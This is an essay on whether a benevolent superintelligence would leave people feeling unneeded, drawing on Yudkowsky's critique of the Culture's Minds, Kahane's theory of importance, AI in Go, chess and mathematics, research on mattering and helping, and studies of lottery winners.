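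In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the Culture the fictional utopia to beat, then lists its faults. Its games are very complicated but have no lasting effect on the players' lives, and people who want something ask a Mind how to get it. His main complaint is about the Minds, whom he compares to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children help Aslan defeat a witch, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why Aslan needs them, since he had gathered an army before they arrived. Yudkowsky says the children are "just along for the ride" and that the plot would make more sense if they had led the army without Aslan.

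This is a little unfair to the children. In the battle, Edmund smashes the wand that the Witch is using to turn Aslan's soldiers to stone, and his brother says the army would have lost without him. Much of the book also depends on Edmund's earlier decision to betray the others. Still, Aslan could have dealt with the wand himself if he had come sooner, which is Yudkowsky's point.

Some readers defend the Minds by arguing that the real problem is their meddling. In *The Player of Games*, for example, they manoeuvre a champion game-player into bringing down an empire without telling him their purpose. A law could forbid such meddling. Yudkowsky replies that he would object to the Minds even if they never interfered. He asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth, freedom and technology without any Minds "to usurp the role of main character", and asks whether they wouldn't prefer that.

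He does not think greater minds diminish people merely by existing. He believes the universe is so large that it already contains minds far more impressive than his own, and they don't trouble him. He objects to creating new ones on the same playing field as people who are already alive, at least until those people have had a chance to grow. This is the "amputation" in his title. He also wanted the first superintelligence to have no subjective experience if possible, because creating a sentient one could not be undone and he thought nobody had the right to make that choice for everyone else.

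Banks was more cheerful. In his 1994 essay "A Few Notes on the Culture", he described human work there as indistinguishable from play, and thought people make their own meanings whether they like it or not. In "Why the Culture Wins" (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath argued that once technology has solved the problem of production, societies no longer succeed by organizing work or armies well, and the most attractive ones spread. He thought the Culture's citizens are free to do anything but have little reason to choose one thing over another, so their most serious project is making other civilizations more like their own. If Heath is right, much of the emptiness would remain even if the Culture lost its Minds and kept its wealth.

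### Value, rank, difference and role

Being the "main character" could mean several things. Suppose Ines has been a doctor in a remote province for thirty years. Her life has *value*, because she enjoys it, loves her family and treats people honestly. She has a *rank*, because she is the best doctor in the province. She makes a *difference*, because some of her patients would have died without her. She has a *role* in the province's history, because everyone remembers her keeping the clinic open during the flood. Then a benevolent AI arrives that is far better at medicine than she is.

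A superintelligence cannot reduce the value of Ines's life just by existing. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that what something is worth in itself does not depend on its surroundings. Pain is as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, and Ines's marriage is as happy as it was before. But Kahane thinks significance does depend on surroundings. To be significant, something must make enough of a difference to deserve attention, and how much it deserves depends on what else there is to attend to. For example, a stain on your suit may bother you on an ordinary day, but not when you have just seen a terrible accident.

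Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* develops this into a more exact theory. A thing's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the value there, compared with the other things in it. The playwright Ben Jonson would have been much more important if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's plays and their influence had stayed the same. Shakespeare reduced Jonson's importance without interfering with him, which is what Yudkowsky thinks the Minds do to people.

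Suppose medicine saves 40 lives a year in the province, and Ines saves 30 of them. The AI then cures diseases that nobody could treat before and saves another 960 people. Ines still saves 30, but her share has fallen from 75% to 3%. Suppose also that the AI would have saved her 30 patients if she had stayed at home. Kahane allows the difference someone makes to be measured either by what they actually bring about or by what would have been lost without them. Ines makes some difference on the first measure, because she brings about 3% of the rescues, but none on the second, because her patients would have survived anyway.

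The doctor's role is harder to take away, because a later AI can't change the fact that she kept the clinic open during the flood. But if AI handles every future flood, the next doctor may never have such a role.

In Kahane's theory, importance is relative to a domain, which also helps explain what Yudkowsky means by a playing field. A brilliant AI doctor in another galaxy would not affect Ines's share of the rescues in her province. Kahane argues that if humanity is alone, it may be the most important thing in the universe, however small it is, but would lose nearly all this importance if the universe were full of other intelligent life. Yudkowsky believes the universe is full of such life, so he has already given up that kind of importance, but he wants people to keep their local importance.

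Building an AI without experiences, as he prefers, would protect only part of it. People might remain the only beings nearby, apart from animals, whose lives had value in themselves. But a machine without experiences could still save 960 lives, so Ines's share would fall to 3% anyway.

This reasoning can easily be taken too far. Lovett and Riedener's *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019) examines the view that how much it is fitting to care about a thing depends on its share of all the value in the world. On that view, if an AI filled distant planets with happy people, you should care less about your mother's operation. This might be a sensible rule for an editor choosing front-page stories, but it is a bad guide to how much to care about a parent. Kahane accepts that some things deserve special attention from a person's own standpoint.

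Kahane, in *Importance, Fame, And Death*, defends the wish to be important, though it may sound like vanity, provided that the person makes a good difference and does so through what they set out to do. A laboratory technician who carelessly starts a global epidemic becomes very important but gains nothing worth having. A cancer researcher should mainly want patients to have a cure, but may also hope to be the one who finds it. It would be vicious of her to want no cure to be found unless she finds it. By this standard, Ines can be sorry about the AI as long as she is gladder about the 960 people.

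Kahane also distinguishes importance from meaning. Someone who bravely brings up a flourishing family in hard circumstances has a meaningful life that deserves admiration, though not from the whole world. Bill Clinton's life may have become more meaningful since he left the White House, but he is far less important now. An AI could make presidents and leading scientists much less important while leaving the parent's life about as meaningful as before.

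### Gods and gifted neighbours

Billions of people already believe that they live with a vastly superior mind, and they generally do not find it humiliating. Many think that only God could make their lives significant. Kahane thinks that God's existence would instead make human lives less significant. If a perfect being exists, people cannot be the most valuable things in the universe, and they would probably rank below the angels and matter less than Satan.

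Both can be right if believers care less about rank than about being loved by God and having a part in God's plans. Their example suggests people can accept a very low rank without feeling insignificant. But the God most of them believe in leaves medicine and mathematics largely to people. A believer who prays for a sick child usually calls a doctor too, and the doctor still makes a difference. Yudkowsky would reject the example anyway, since he thinks Christianity has the same problem as Narnia.

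Most people also live alongside others who are more gifted than they are. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concedes that something would be lost if AI took over the most ambitious work, but asks what fraction of people are needed for it now. Most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, so he suggests that the rest of us "should just get over ourselves". Kahane adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's line about hell to say that "insignificance is other people", and agrees that nearly every individual is already insignificant on the scale of the Earth.

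This answer works well for the worry about rank, since most people never had a high rank to lose, but less well for the worry about whether people make a difference. Shakespeare could write only so many plays a year, so the London theatres still needed other playwrights such as Jonson. A superintelligence could run enough copies of itself to do all the available work, so other people's contributions might no longer be needed.

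One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought trade would keep people useful, because a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specializing. Another replied with a calculation. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a person can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the resources that support the person were used to run a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. A benevolent AI would not sacrifice people to run more Minds, so the person could keep making one of the 501 widgets, but the Mind would make the other 500 and all the gadgets.

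The first of these commenters also argued that the Culture's humans need the Minds for protection, because human civilizations have often fallen to people who sought glory through war, and only something stronger could stop such people. If so, nobody can have the Culture's safety without its Minds, and the choice in Yudkowsky's question does not exist. The protection could easily be worth more than the importance humans lose, but they would still lose it. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply by asking whether his critics were admitting that the Minds were a necessary evil.

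### Go and chess

Machines have already surpassed people in a few fields, so we can see how people respond. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired in November 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game.

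Lee had lost a rank that few players ever hold, but the professionals who carried on got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move against the one a strong Go program would have played. After superhuman programs appeared, the players' decisions improved markedly. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

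The man with the satellite navigation lost his sense of direction because he used the device on every journey. Go players study with a machine but can't use it when they compete, so they have a reason to learn from it. They have become stronger, even though they have fallen further behind the best machines.

Chess players have had longer to get used to losing to machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone. Chess.com still passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts must be inactive, and the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of new players. People clearly did not give up the game, though membership figures don't show whether a win feels as significant as it did in 1990.

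In correspondence chess, where opponents have days to think about a move, the international federation lets players consult computers. At the highest level, nearly all games now end in draws. People still enter, but it has become hard for a player to contribute anything that changes the result. Research may have more in common with correspondence chess than with chess played across a board.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

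Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. In July 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced another AI result, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great time to be alive". On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution built on human work and covered only the case where an outside force acts on the fluid.

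Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company. Ono told about 150 students and researchers that the profession they were entering might disappear. They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, called the change "seismic and irreversible". Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, expected that any theorems he still proved would be for his own or other people's "enjoyment or edification", not because anyone needed him to prove them.

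On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he reports that their nine-year-old son taunted her about the robot that had solved her problem. She could not read the paper without help from an AI, and called its central construction "alien craziness". But she had always believed the conjecture, so the proof also vindicated her. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and could imagine a "heavenly" future in which AI would help mathematicians check and carry out their ideas.

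The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, objecting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone may solve mathematical problems, even a hated corporation. He saw no public benefit in reserving problems for people, and no way to enforce such a rule. If the objection is that machines should leave problems unsolved so that mathematicians can have the credit, it resembles the wish that Kahane calls vicious.

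A better objection is that people may stop learning to do mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who attended a meeting at OpenAI's offices in August, said in a story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise could be "totally lost". That would be a loss for other people as well as mathematicians.

On 20 November an Anthropic researcher announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would not be satisfied until they could explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which would probably take years.

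### Can research keep its people?

People kept playing board games after computers surpassed them partly because, as in the village chess match, only the players can settle which of them is better. Organizers can also ban computers without depriving anybody, since nobody outside the tournament needs the winning move. Research is different because a patient needs the cure and an engineer may need the theorem. If one university banned AI from research, another would find the result.

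Mathematicians have sometimes coped by changing what they count as mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts Jordan Ellenberg's 2014 prediction that if machines took over much of what was then called research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation". Braverman (2026) openly defends this kind of change in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. Mathematicians can value proofs less now that machines produce them easily, just as appraisers could fairly lower the price of gold if someone invented alchemy. They must then decide for themselves what is worth doing. Braverman mentions colleagues who do mathematics for understanding, sport or joy.

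Enjoyment of the work itself should survive best. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying, and that working on a problem with a blank sheet of paper can be as absorbing as it was before AI. Its author still feels grief as well as excitement.

Treating research as a sport is more difficult, because the usual way to win is to be first. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example that does not involve AI. Bessis had left academia and founded a start-up when he announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, then realized that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. An AI that publishes hundreds of theorems at once could remove that incentive across a whole field. Mathematicians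 could still hold contests with sealed answers, as they do for schoolchildren, but the winner would not have discovered anything new.

Understanding is still left to people, because an AI cannot understand something on their behalf. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has written new rules for 2027 with this in mind. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The two previous STOC conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's list shows 1,665.

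The committee allows authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose how. Each author may submit at most five papers, all listed authors must be human, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk.

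These rules can ensure that somebody understands a proof, but not that a person found it. The committee wants speakers to understand their work because the conference is a place for researchers to meet, and a speaker who can't answer questions is no use to the audience. The experiment is sensible, but it gives people a role in explaining discoveries rather than making them, and a superintelligence might be better at explaining them too.

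Braverman wants mathematically trained people spread throughout government, industry and everyday life because, if machines do most of the thinking, someone has to be able to question what they produce. This practical reason is strong today, and the assembly that must judge an AI's plans would need such people. The reason would weaken if everyone had good grounds to trust the AI.

If no one needed mathematicians for their results, mathematics might have to survive as chess does, on people's interest in the subject and in one another. That may be harder for mathematics. Chess has millions of amateurs and needs only a few professionals, whereas research mathematics takes many years of training, and universities have paid people to do it partly because they wanted the results. But if a benevolent AI provided for everyone, mathematicians would not need a salary. In 1657 Pierre de Fermat, a magistrate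 who did mathematics in his spare time, challenged the English to solve a problem. Although Fermat said he had already solved it, Lord Brouncker, a viscount who did not need to earn a living, worked on it and found a method.

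## Being needed by other people

Near the end of *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains that the Minds do not need the Culture's humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed." If Fermat had already solved the problem he posed, he did not need Brouncker's method, but he still needed somebody to take up his challenge. People mostly need one another for more ordinary things, and a kind AI could take over many of them.

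Banks noticed the problem too, writing in *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, that the Culture could satisfy every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless", which its humans shared with its machines. So the Culture looks for less advanced civilizations to improve. Yudkowsky replies that a good life should not need good works to justify it, and that the Minds could do those works better and faster anyway. A commenter pointed out that a handful of humans in the novels can always reach the right decision, and the Culture greatly respects them. But they are a few among trillions, and Banks had to give them an almost magical talent to make them useful to the Minds.

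Most people could bear being useless to a Mind if their children and friends still needed them. Yudkowsky's complaint becomes more serious if an AI also makes people unnecessary to one another.

### How people could stop asking

Suppose Marek, a retired electrician, has a daughter, Ania, who rings him whenever something in her flat stops working. When her hall lights failed last winter, he found the fault in four minutes, and they talked for another half an hour about her new manager and his bad knee. Then Ania gets an AI that can find a fault from a photograph and send a robot to mend it. It answers at midnight, and she never feels she is bothering it. She loves her father as much as before, but the next time the lights go out, she asks the AI instead of ringing him.

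The same could happen to the aunt who knows how long to roast a goose, the nurse who sits with a frightened patient, the colleague who trains new recruits, and the friend people call after a break-up. Nobody would have to set out to replace them, because people would turn to the AI if it were even slightly better or easier to ask.

Ania weighs the trouble of ringing her father against the convenience of the AI, and he isn't there to say he would like her to ring. In experiments by the psychologists Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley (2022), people who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to give it and how happy helping would make them. So people may well ask an AI for many things that a friend would have been glad to help with. Marek can't fix this on his own, because offering help doesn't make Ania need it. He may also stop ringing her about his phone, since it is easier to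 ask a favour of someone who asks for favours in return.

### Measuring mattering

In 1981 the sociologists Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough described mattering as being of interest and importance to the significant people in one's life. *Mattering, Depression, & Suicide* traces their idea to the philosopher and psychologist William James, who proposed in 1890 that human well-being depends on being noticed. For Rosenberg and McCullough, you matter when other people pay attention to you, consider you important and depend on you. Later versions added being missed and *ego-extension*, which means that others feel your successes and failures partly as their own.

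Gregory Elliott, a sociologist at Brown University, divides mattering into awareness, importance and reliance. Scientific American's *Do You ‘Matter’ to Others?* explains reliance as having people who would come to you for help, support or advice. Some psychologists now put more weight on what a person contributes. *Mattering Mediates Between Fairness and Well-being* describes their view that people matter when they feel valued and add value to themselves and others.

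Marek's loss would be hard to see on the usual questionnaires. *Examining the Psychometric Properties of Four Mattering Constructs Through Rasch Modeling* describes a version of the General Mattering Scale with six questions, such as "How important are you to others?" Each answer scores from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot), so totals run from 6 to 24. One question asks how much other people depend on you. Suppose Marek answers "a lot" to every question, and then an AI takes over every job he did for his family, who still love him. If only his answer about dependence changes, from "a lot" to "not at all", his total falls from 24 to 21, which still suggests that he matters a great deal.

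The Anti-Mattering Scale could miss the change altogether. *Anti-mattering mediates the relationship between social-responsibility misalignments and mental health problems* lists the scale's five questions, which cover whether people feel that they don't matter, or will never matter to certain people, and whether others have made them feel insignificant, invisible or not worth listening to. None covers whether anybody relies on them. Marek would score worse only if losing his usefulness also made him feel unimportant. Researchers who want to know what AI does to people like him should therefore report reliance separately, as Elliott's division allows.

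Some people may not want to be relied on. In *The Mattering Instinct* (2026), the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein argues that people can't help giving themselves a great deal of attention and long to show that they deserve it. Some seek this through other people, and others through God, an achievement that meets their own standards, or beating their rivals. If Goldstein is right, Yudkowsky's remark that humans need to be needed is too sweeping. A hermit who prays all day could live beside a superintelligence without minding that nobody asks for help, though Marek, who would rather fix the lights, would still mind.

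### Two floors of a nursing home

The best-known experiment on giving people something to be responsible for took place in a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether residents were frail partly because they had so few decisions to make. The home's administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices, and gave them each a plant to look after. The administrator told residents on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants.

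The fourth-floor residents became more alert and active, and their general sense of well-being improved. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives happiness scores for 45 residents. Between the week before the administrator's talks and three weeks after, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second.

When Langer and Rodin followed up eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15%), against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group (30%). They first reported this difference as highly significant but published a correction a year later. The corrected *p*-value was about 0.08 (Green, 2014), so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve.

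Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Hall's more damaging objection is that the researchers assigned whole floors instead of individuals, so the fourth floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff. With only one floor in each group, no statistical test can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the floor. The treatment also combined the talk, the choices and the plant, so even if it worked, nobody can tell whether having a living thing that depended on them helped the residents.

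In a related trial the same year, Richard Schulz randomly assigned 40 individual residents of a retirement home to four groups and sent students to visit three of the groups over two months. One group decided when the visitors came and how long they stayed, another knew the times in advance, and a third got visits without warning. Residents who could choose or predict the visits did better than the others on measures of health and activity. The students did not need the residents for anything, so the trial is evidence about control and predictability rather than about being needed. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later found that after the visits ended, the residents who had benefited declined while the others stayed much the same. Projects that give old people a temporary role may carry a similar risk, which their planners should consider.

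### Giving help and living longer

Stephanie Brown, a psychologist then at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues studied whether people benefit more from giving support or from receiving it. In *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it* (2003), they tracked deaths among 423 older married couples over five years. People were less likely to die if they gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse. Receiving support made no difference once the researchers accounted for giving. The University of Michigan's *People who give, live longer* reported that people who had given no help were more than twice as likely to die as those who had given some. About three-quarters of the men and women had given practical help in the previous year.

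Poor health can keep people from helping others and also make them more likely to die. Brown and her colleagues adjusted for health, mental health, personality and the state of the marriage, but they could not adjust for factors they had not measured. Science News' *Giving Aid, Staying Alive* reports that they did not know whether people taught to support others would live longer as a result.

Tara Gruenewald and colleagues (2007) asked people in their seventies how often they felt useful to others, then followed them for seven years. Those who rarely or never felt useful were more likely to become disabled or die. Feeling useful is closer to what Marek might lose than a count of favours is, but this measure has the same weakness, because people whose health is already failing may correctly judge that they have become less useful.

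The Baltimore Experience Corps trial gives better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assigned 702 people aged 60 or over either to volunteer in public elementary schools for about fifteen hours a week over two school years, or to a comparison group without that role. The volunteers came to feel more strongly than the comparison group that they were contributing to younger generations, and had a stronger desire to do so. Because the assignment was random, the programme very probably caused the difference. It also got people out of the house and gave them new colleagues, so being needed may have been only part of what helped. Still, the volunteers did work that was needed, because the schools were short of adults and some of the children were struggling to read.

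People can also be needed too much. In a 1999 study by Schulz and Scott Beach, older people who found it a strain to look after a disabled husband or wife were 63% more likely to die over about four years than those whose spouses were not disabled. This study was also observational, but most exhausted carers would accept help without evidence from a trial. An AI that could lift and wash a sick man and sit up with him at night might let his wife spend time with him as a spouse instead of a carer.

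Randomized evidence supports the claim that a useful role makes older people feel more useful, and Schulz's trial supports a short-term benefit from having control over the visits they receive. People who help others or feel useful also live longer, but this is only known as a correlation. No randomized trial has tested what happens when an AI does everything that family members used to do for one another.

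### Colleagues, forums and companions

Some of this displacement may have begun already. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025). Some said they now took to Claude the questions they would once have asked a colleague. Unusually, the report also includes someone who used to be asked such questions. This senior employee was sad that junior staff came by less often, but admitted that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. Others had noticed no change in how they worked together. The study had no comparison group, and people who build an AI for a living may rely on it more than most.

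Programmers also used to answer strangers' questions for free on the website Stack Overflow. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall. Some of the people who answered must have missed being useful, though others were probably glad to stop explaining the same error repeatedly.

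Companionship is harder to judge. Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025, and about a third had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Most companion users still spent more time with their friends than with the AI. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), 981 adults talked to a chatbot every day, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more, and there was no group without a chatbot for comparison. Neither study included the friends these people might otherwise have confided in.

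### Needed for a service or wanted as a person

Ania still wants her father's company at Sunday lunch. A hopeful reader might say the AI has taken away the chores and left the part that mattered. Parents already go through something like this. They spend years making themselves unnecessary, and most are proud when a child can cook, pay rent and choose a doctor without them. A mother who kept her grown son helpless so that he would go on needing her would seriously wrong him.

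Being wanted even involves a kind of need, since Ania relies on her father to turn up on Sundays. But Marek already has a relationship with his daughter, while people who move to a new city have to form new relationships, and these often begin when someone needs something. One neighbour borrows a ladder from another, or a new recruit asks the woman at the next desk how the expenses system works, and a year later they are friends. If everyone asks an AI instead, existing relationships may survive while new ones become rarer. Yudkowsky's digest of his posts ends by advising novelists that life will never become boringly easy for characters who can "make things difficult for each other". But neighbours with perfect machines would have fewer reasons to help or harm each other.

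Losing the chores would also hurt some people more than others. A shy man may be awkward at Sunday lunch but very good at fixing fuse boxes, and fixing things lets him show affection without having to talk about it. He can also get better at repairs by trying, while trying does much less to make someone lovable. People with charm and large families would hardly notice that nobody needed their skills, but the widower on his smallholding would lose his easiest way back into company, which was to be useful to someone.

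### Need that somebody keeps up on purpose

Ania might loosen a wire before each of her father's visits so that he has something to mend. He would enjoy the afternoon, but feel like a fool if he found out. Her trick has the same fault as the novelist's secretly arranged sales, because it makes him feel useful when he isn't. She could instead tell him openly that the AI could fix the lights but she would rather he did. Then he wouldn't be fooled, and he would also know that she needs his company and that the lights are an excuse for it.

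A need can be real even if someone created it on purpose. People who buy a puppy choose to have an animal that depends on them for food. Parents who decide to have a baby do much the same, and the baby really does need them. The staff in Connecticut could have watered all the plants, but they left some to the residents. Those plants would have died if the residents had forgotten them and the staff had kept their word to leave the watering to them.

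It matters more who is harmed when the better helper is kept away. Watering a plant clumsily wrongs no one, but a child with meningitis could rightly object if an AI stood back so that a human doctor could feel needed. That is why Yudkowsky objects to giving people "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". If the role is trivial, it won't satisfy them, and if it is important, someone else suffers from their slowness.

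One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed getting around this by creating new people who care little about status. Superintelligences would run simulations in which each existing person could be a hero to them. The new people would have invented memories, but their admiration would be genuine, and their makers would design them to be glad of the arrangement once they learned the truth. They might really need rescuing, but only because somebody had put them in danger to give the hero a purpose. Designing them not to mind makes this worse, if anything, because they are the only ones who might have objected.

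A need is more convincing when it comes from the person who has it than when someone else devises it to cheer up the helper. A woman in labour may have a faultless AI midwife and still want her sister to hold her hand, and the sister's help leaves nobody worse off. Bostrom's defence from entanglement with other people depends on wishes like this one, so it fails for a person whose company nobody wants.

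### Partners who ask for nothing

Romance is where people most want to be wanted, and Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (January 2009) considers what would happen if machines took it over. It begins with a joke from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky uses "catgirl" to mean an artificial lover with no feelings, of whichever sex the owner prefers. Such partners would suit their owners perfectly and want nothing for themselves.

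Yudkowsky thought this would be a terrible idea. Love, in his view, may be the most complicated thing people do, because it combines friendship, kinship and negotiation, and because sympathy makes each person respond to what the other feels, so that you wince when the person you love winces. If people moved the pleasure from all this to something simpler, the most complex kind of fun in human life would disappear. *31 Laws of Fun* extends the point from lovers to everyone, calling any reduction in people's need to deal with one another a step in the wrong direction.

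Complexity is at most part of the objection, since divorce is complicated too and a world with fewer divorces would not be worse. A commenter also questioned whether an artificial lover had to be simple. A chess champion might get more interesting games from a computer than from any human opponent, and a well-designed partner might be just as demanding. Yudkowsky made a better argument in the comments, about sympathy. Someone who lives with a machine that has no feelings must either care about feelings that don't exist or stop caring whether a lover has any. However difficult its designers made it, the machine would gain nothing from being loved.

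Another commenter thought that an unfeeling partner and involuntary celibacy were both pretty bad for people who lose out in love, and that celibacy might be worse. Yudkowsky did not think people should simply put up with their frustrations. He pointed out that men and women are not well designed to make each other happy, and bet that a few small changes to their behaviour or desires could solve 90% of the needless misery. Other readers suggested an AI that gave dating advice or found people suitable partners. Such an AI would help people to need one another, and Ania's AI could do something similar by mentioning that her father knows about fuse boxes.

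Some people would still choose the volcano. Yudkowsky pictured the men with their catgirls on one side of the galaxy and the women with their catboys on the other. He found this sad, but admitted he could not quite argue for imposing his wish to keep humankind together on people who did not share it. A woman who would have married one of those men loses something when he leaves, though she had no right to him, just as Marek has no right to his daughter's phone calls.

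## Evidence from lottery winners, retirees and leisure classes

Marek was already retired when Ania's AI took over the repairs. Nobody had paid him to wire a house in years, and he had got on well enough. Many other people have not had to earn money because they won a lottery, drew a pension or had rich parents, and researchers and historians have recorded what became of some of them. It is more useful to know whether they found things to do, stayed healthy and thought their lives had a purpose than how happy they felt.

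### Lottery winners

The best-known study of lottery winners is also one of the smallest. In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery, and 22 who had not won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' ratings of their present happiness averaged 4.00 and the others' averaged 3.82, a gap that chance could easily produce. The winners took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The study is weak evidence that money can't make people happier for long, though many readers have drawn that conclusion from it. With only 22 winners, the researchers would have missed anything except a very large effect, and they had not measured anyone's happiness before the draw.

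Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) had much better data. They surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, roughly $200,000. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference had not faded after ten years. They also said they were slightly happier, but that difference could have been due to chance. Lindqvist suspects that people answer questions about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and questions about satisfaction based on whether they have what they think they can demand of life.

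The money did not change how satisfied winners were with their health, friends or family. Their mental health improved significantly less than their life satisfaction. The mental health questions covered anxiety and poor sleep as well as whether people felt important, so the total score cannot show whether winners felt less needed.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, used tax records to study about 201,000 Swedish lottery players. Most had won very little, but the sample included nearly 1,500 prizes of more than a million kronor ($140,000). Winning a million kronor reduced a person's yearly earnings by 5.5%, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to work at all. They were no more likely than anyone else to change employer or occupation.

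Americans reacted more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) examined 90,731 working-age people who had won at least $30,000. Every extra $100,000 lowered a winner's chance of having a job by 3.7 percentage points. The drop was 5.2 points in the poorest quarter of winners and 2.3 in the richest, although the richer winners gave up more pay. Winners in both countries also earned less from self-employment, so on the whole they were not leaving their jobs to build businesses.

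The median American lottery winner gained about $44,000 after tax, or $1,900 a year if spread over the rest of a lifetime. Most of these winners still needed their wages almost as much as before, so we can't conclude from them that people want to work whether or not they need the money.

Bigger prizes are a better test of whether people keep working once they don't need the money. *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (Arvey, Harpaz and Liao) surveyed 117 Americans who had won $3.63 million on average. Only 17 of them (14.5%) had stopped working altogether, while 63% had stayed in full-time work with the same employer and 10% had started a business. Those who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies that the 17 who stopped had won an average of nearly $10 million. Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and those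 who still had a job may have been more likely to reply.

Other surveys have found very different quitting rates among winners. The sociologist Roy Kaplan found in 1978 that nearly 80% of million-dollar winners had left their jobs, but in a later survey only 11% of winners had. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12% of winners in Sweden had quit. About 24% had taken full-time unpaid leave and 16% had cut their hours, but 62% had done none of these things.

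Arvey and his colleagues also asked winners how important work was in their lives. Among the biggest winners, those who considered work central were much less likely to have quit. The importance of work made little difference among small winners, presumably because they could not afford to quit. The researchers asked only after the win, so some people may have decided that work was important because they were still doing it. A 64-year-old bus driver told them that his $20 million was "just a bonus that came my way" and would not affect his work habits.

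A win may also change less for people with a family to look after. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, a study of the Dutch State Lottery, found that winners worked fewer hours but seldom left the labour force, and that the effect appeared mainly among young single people without children.

### A thousand dollars a month

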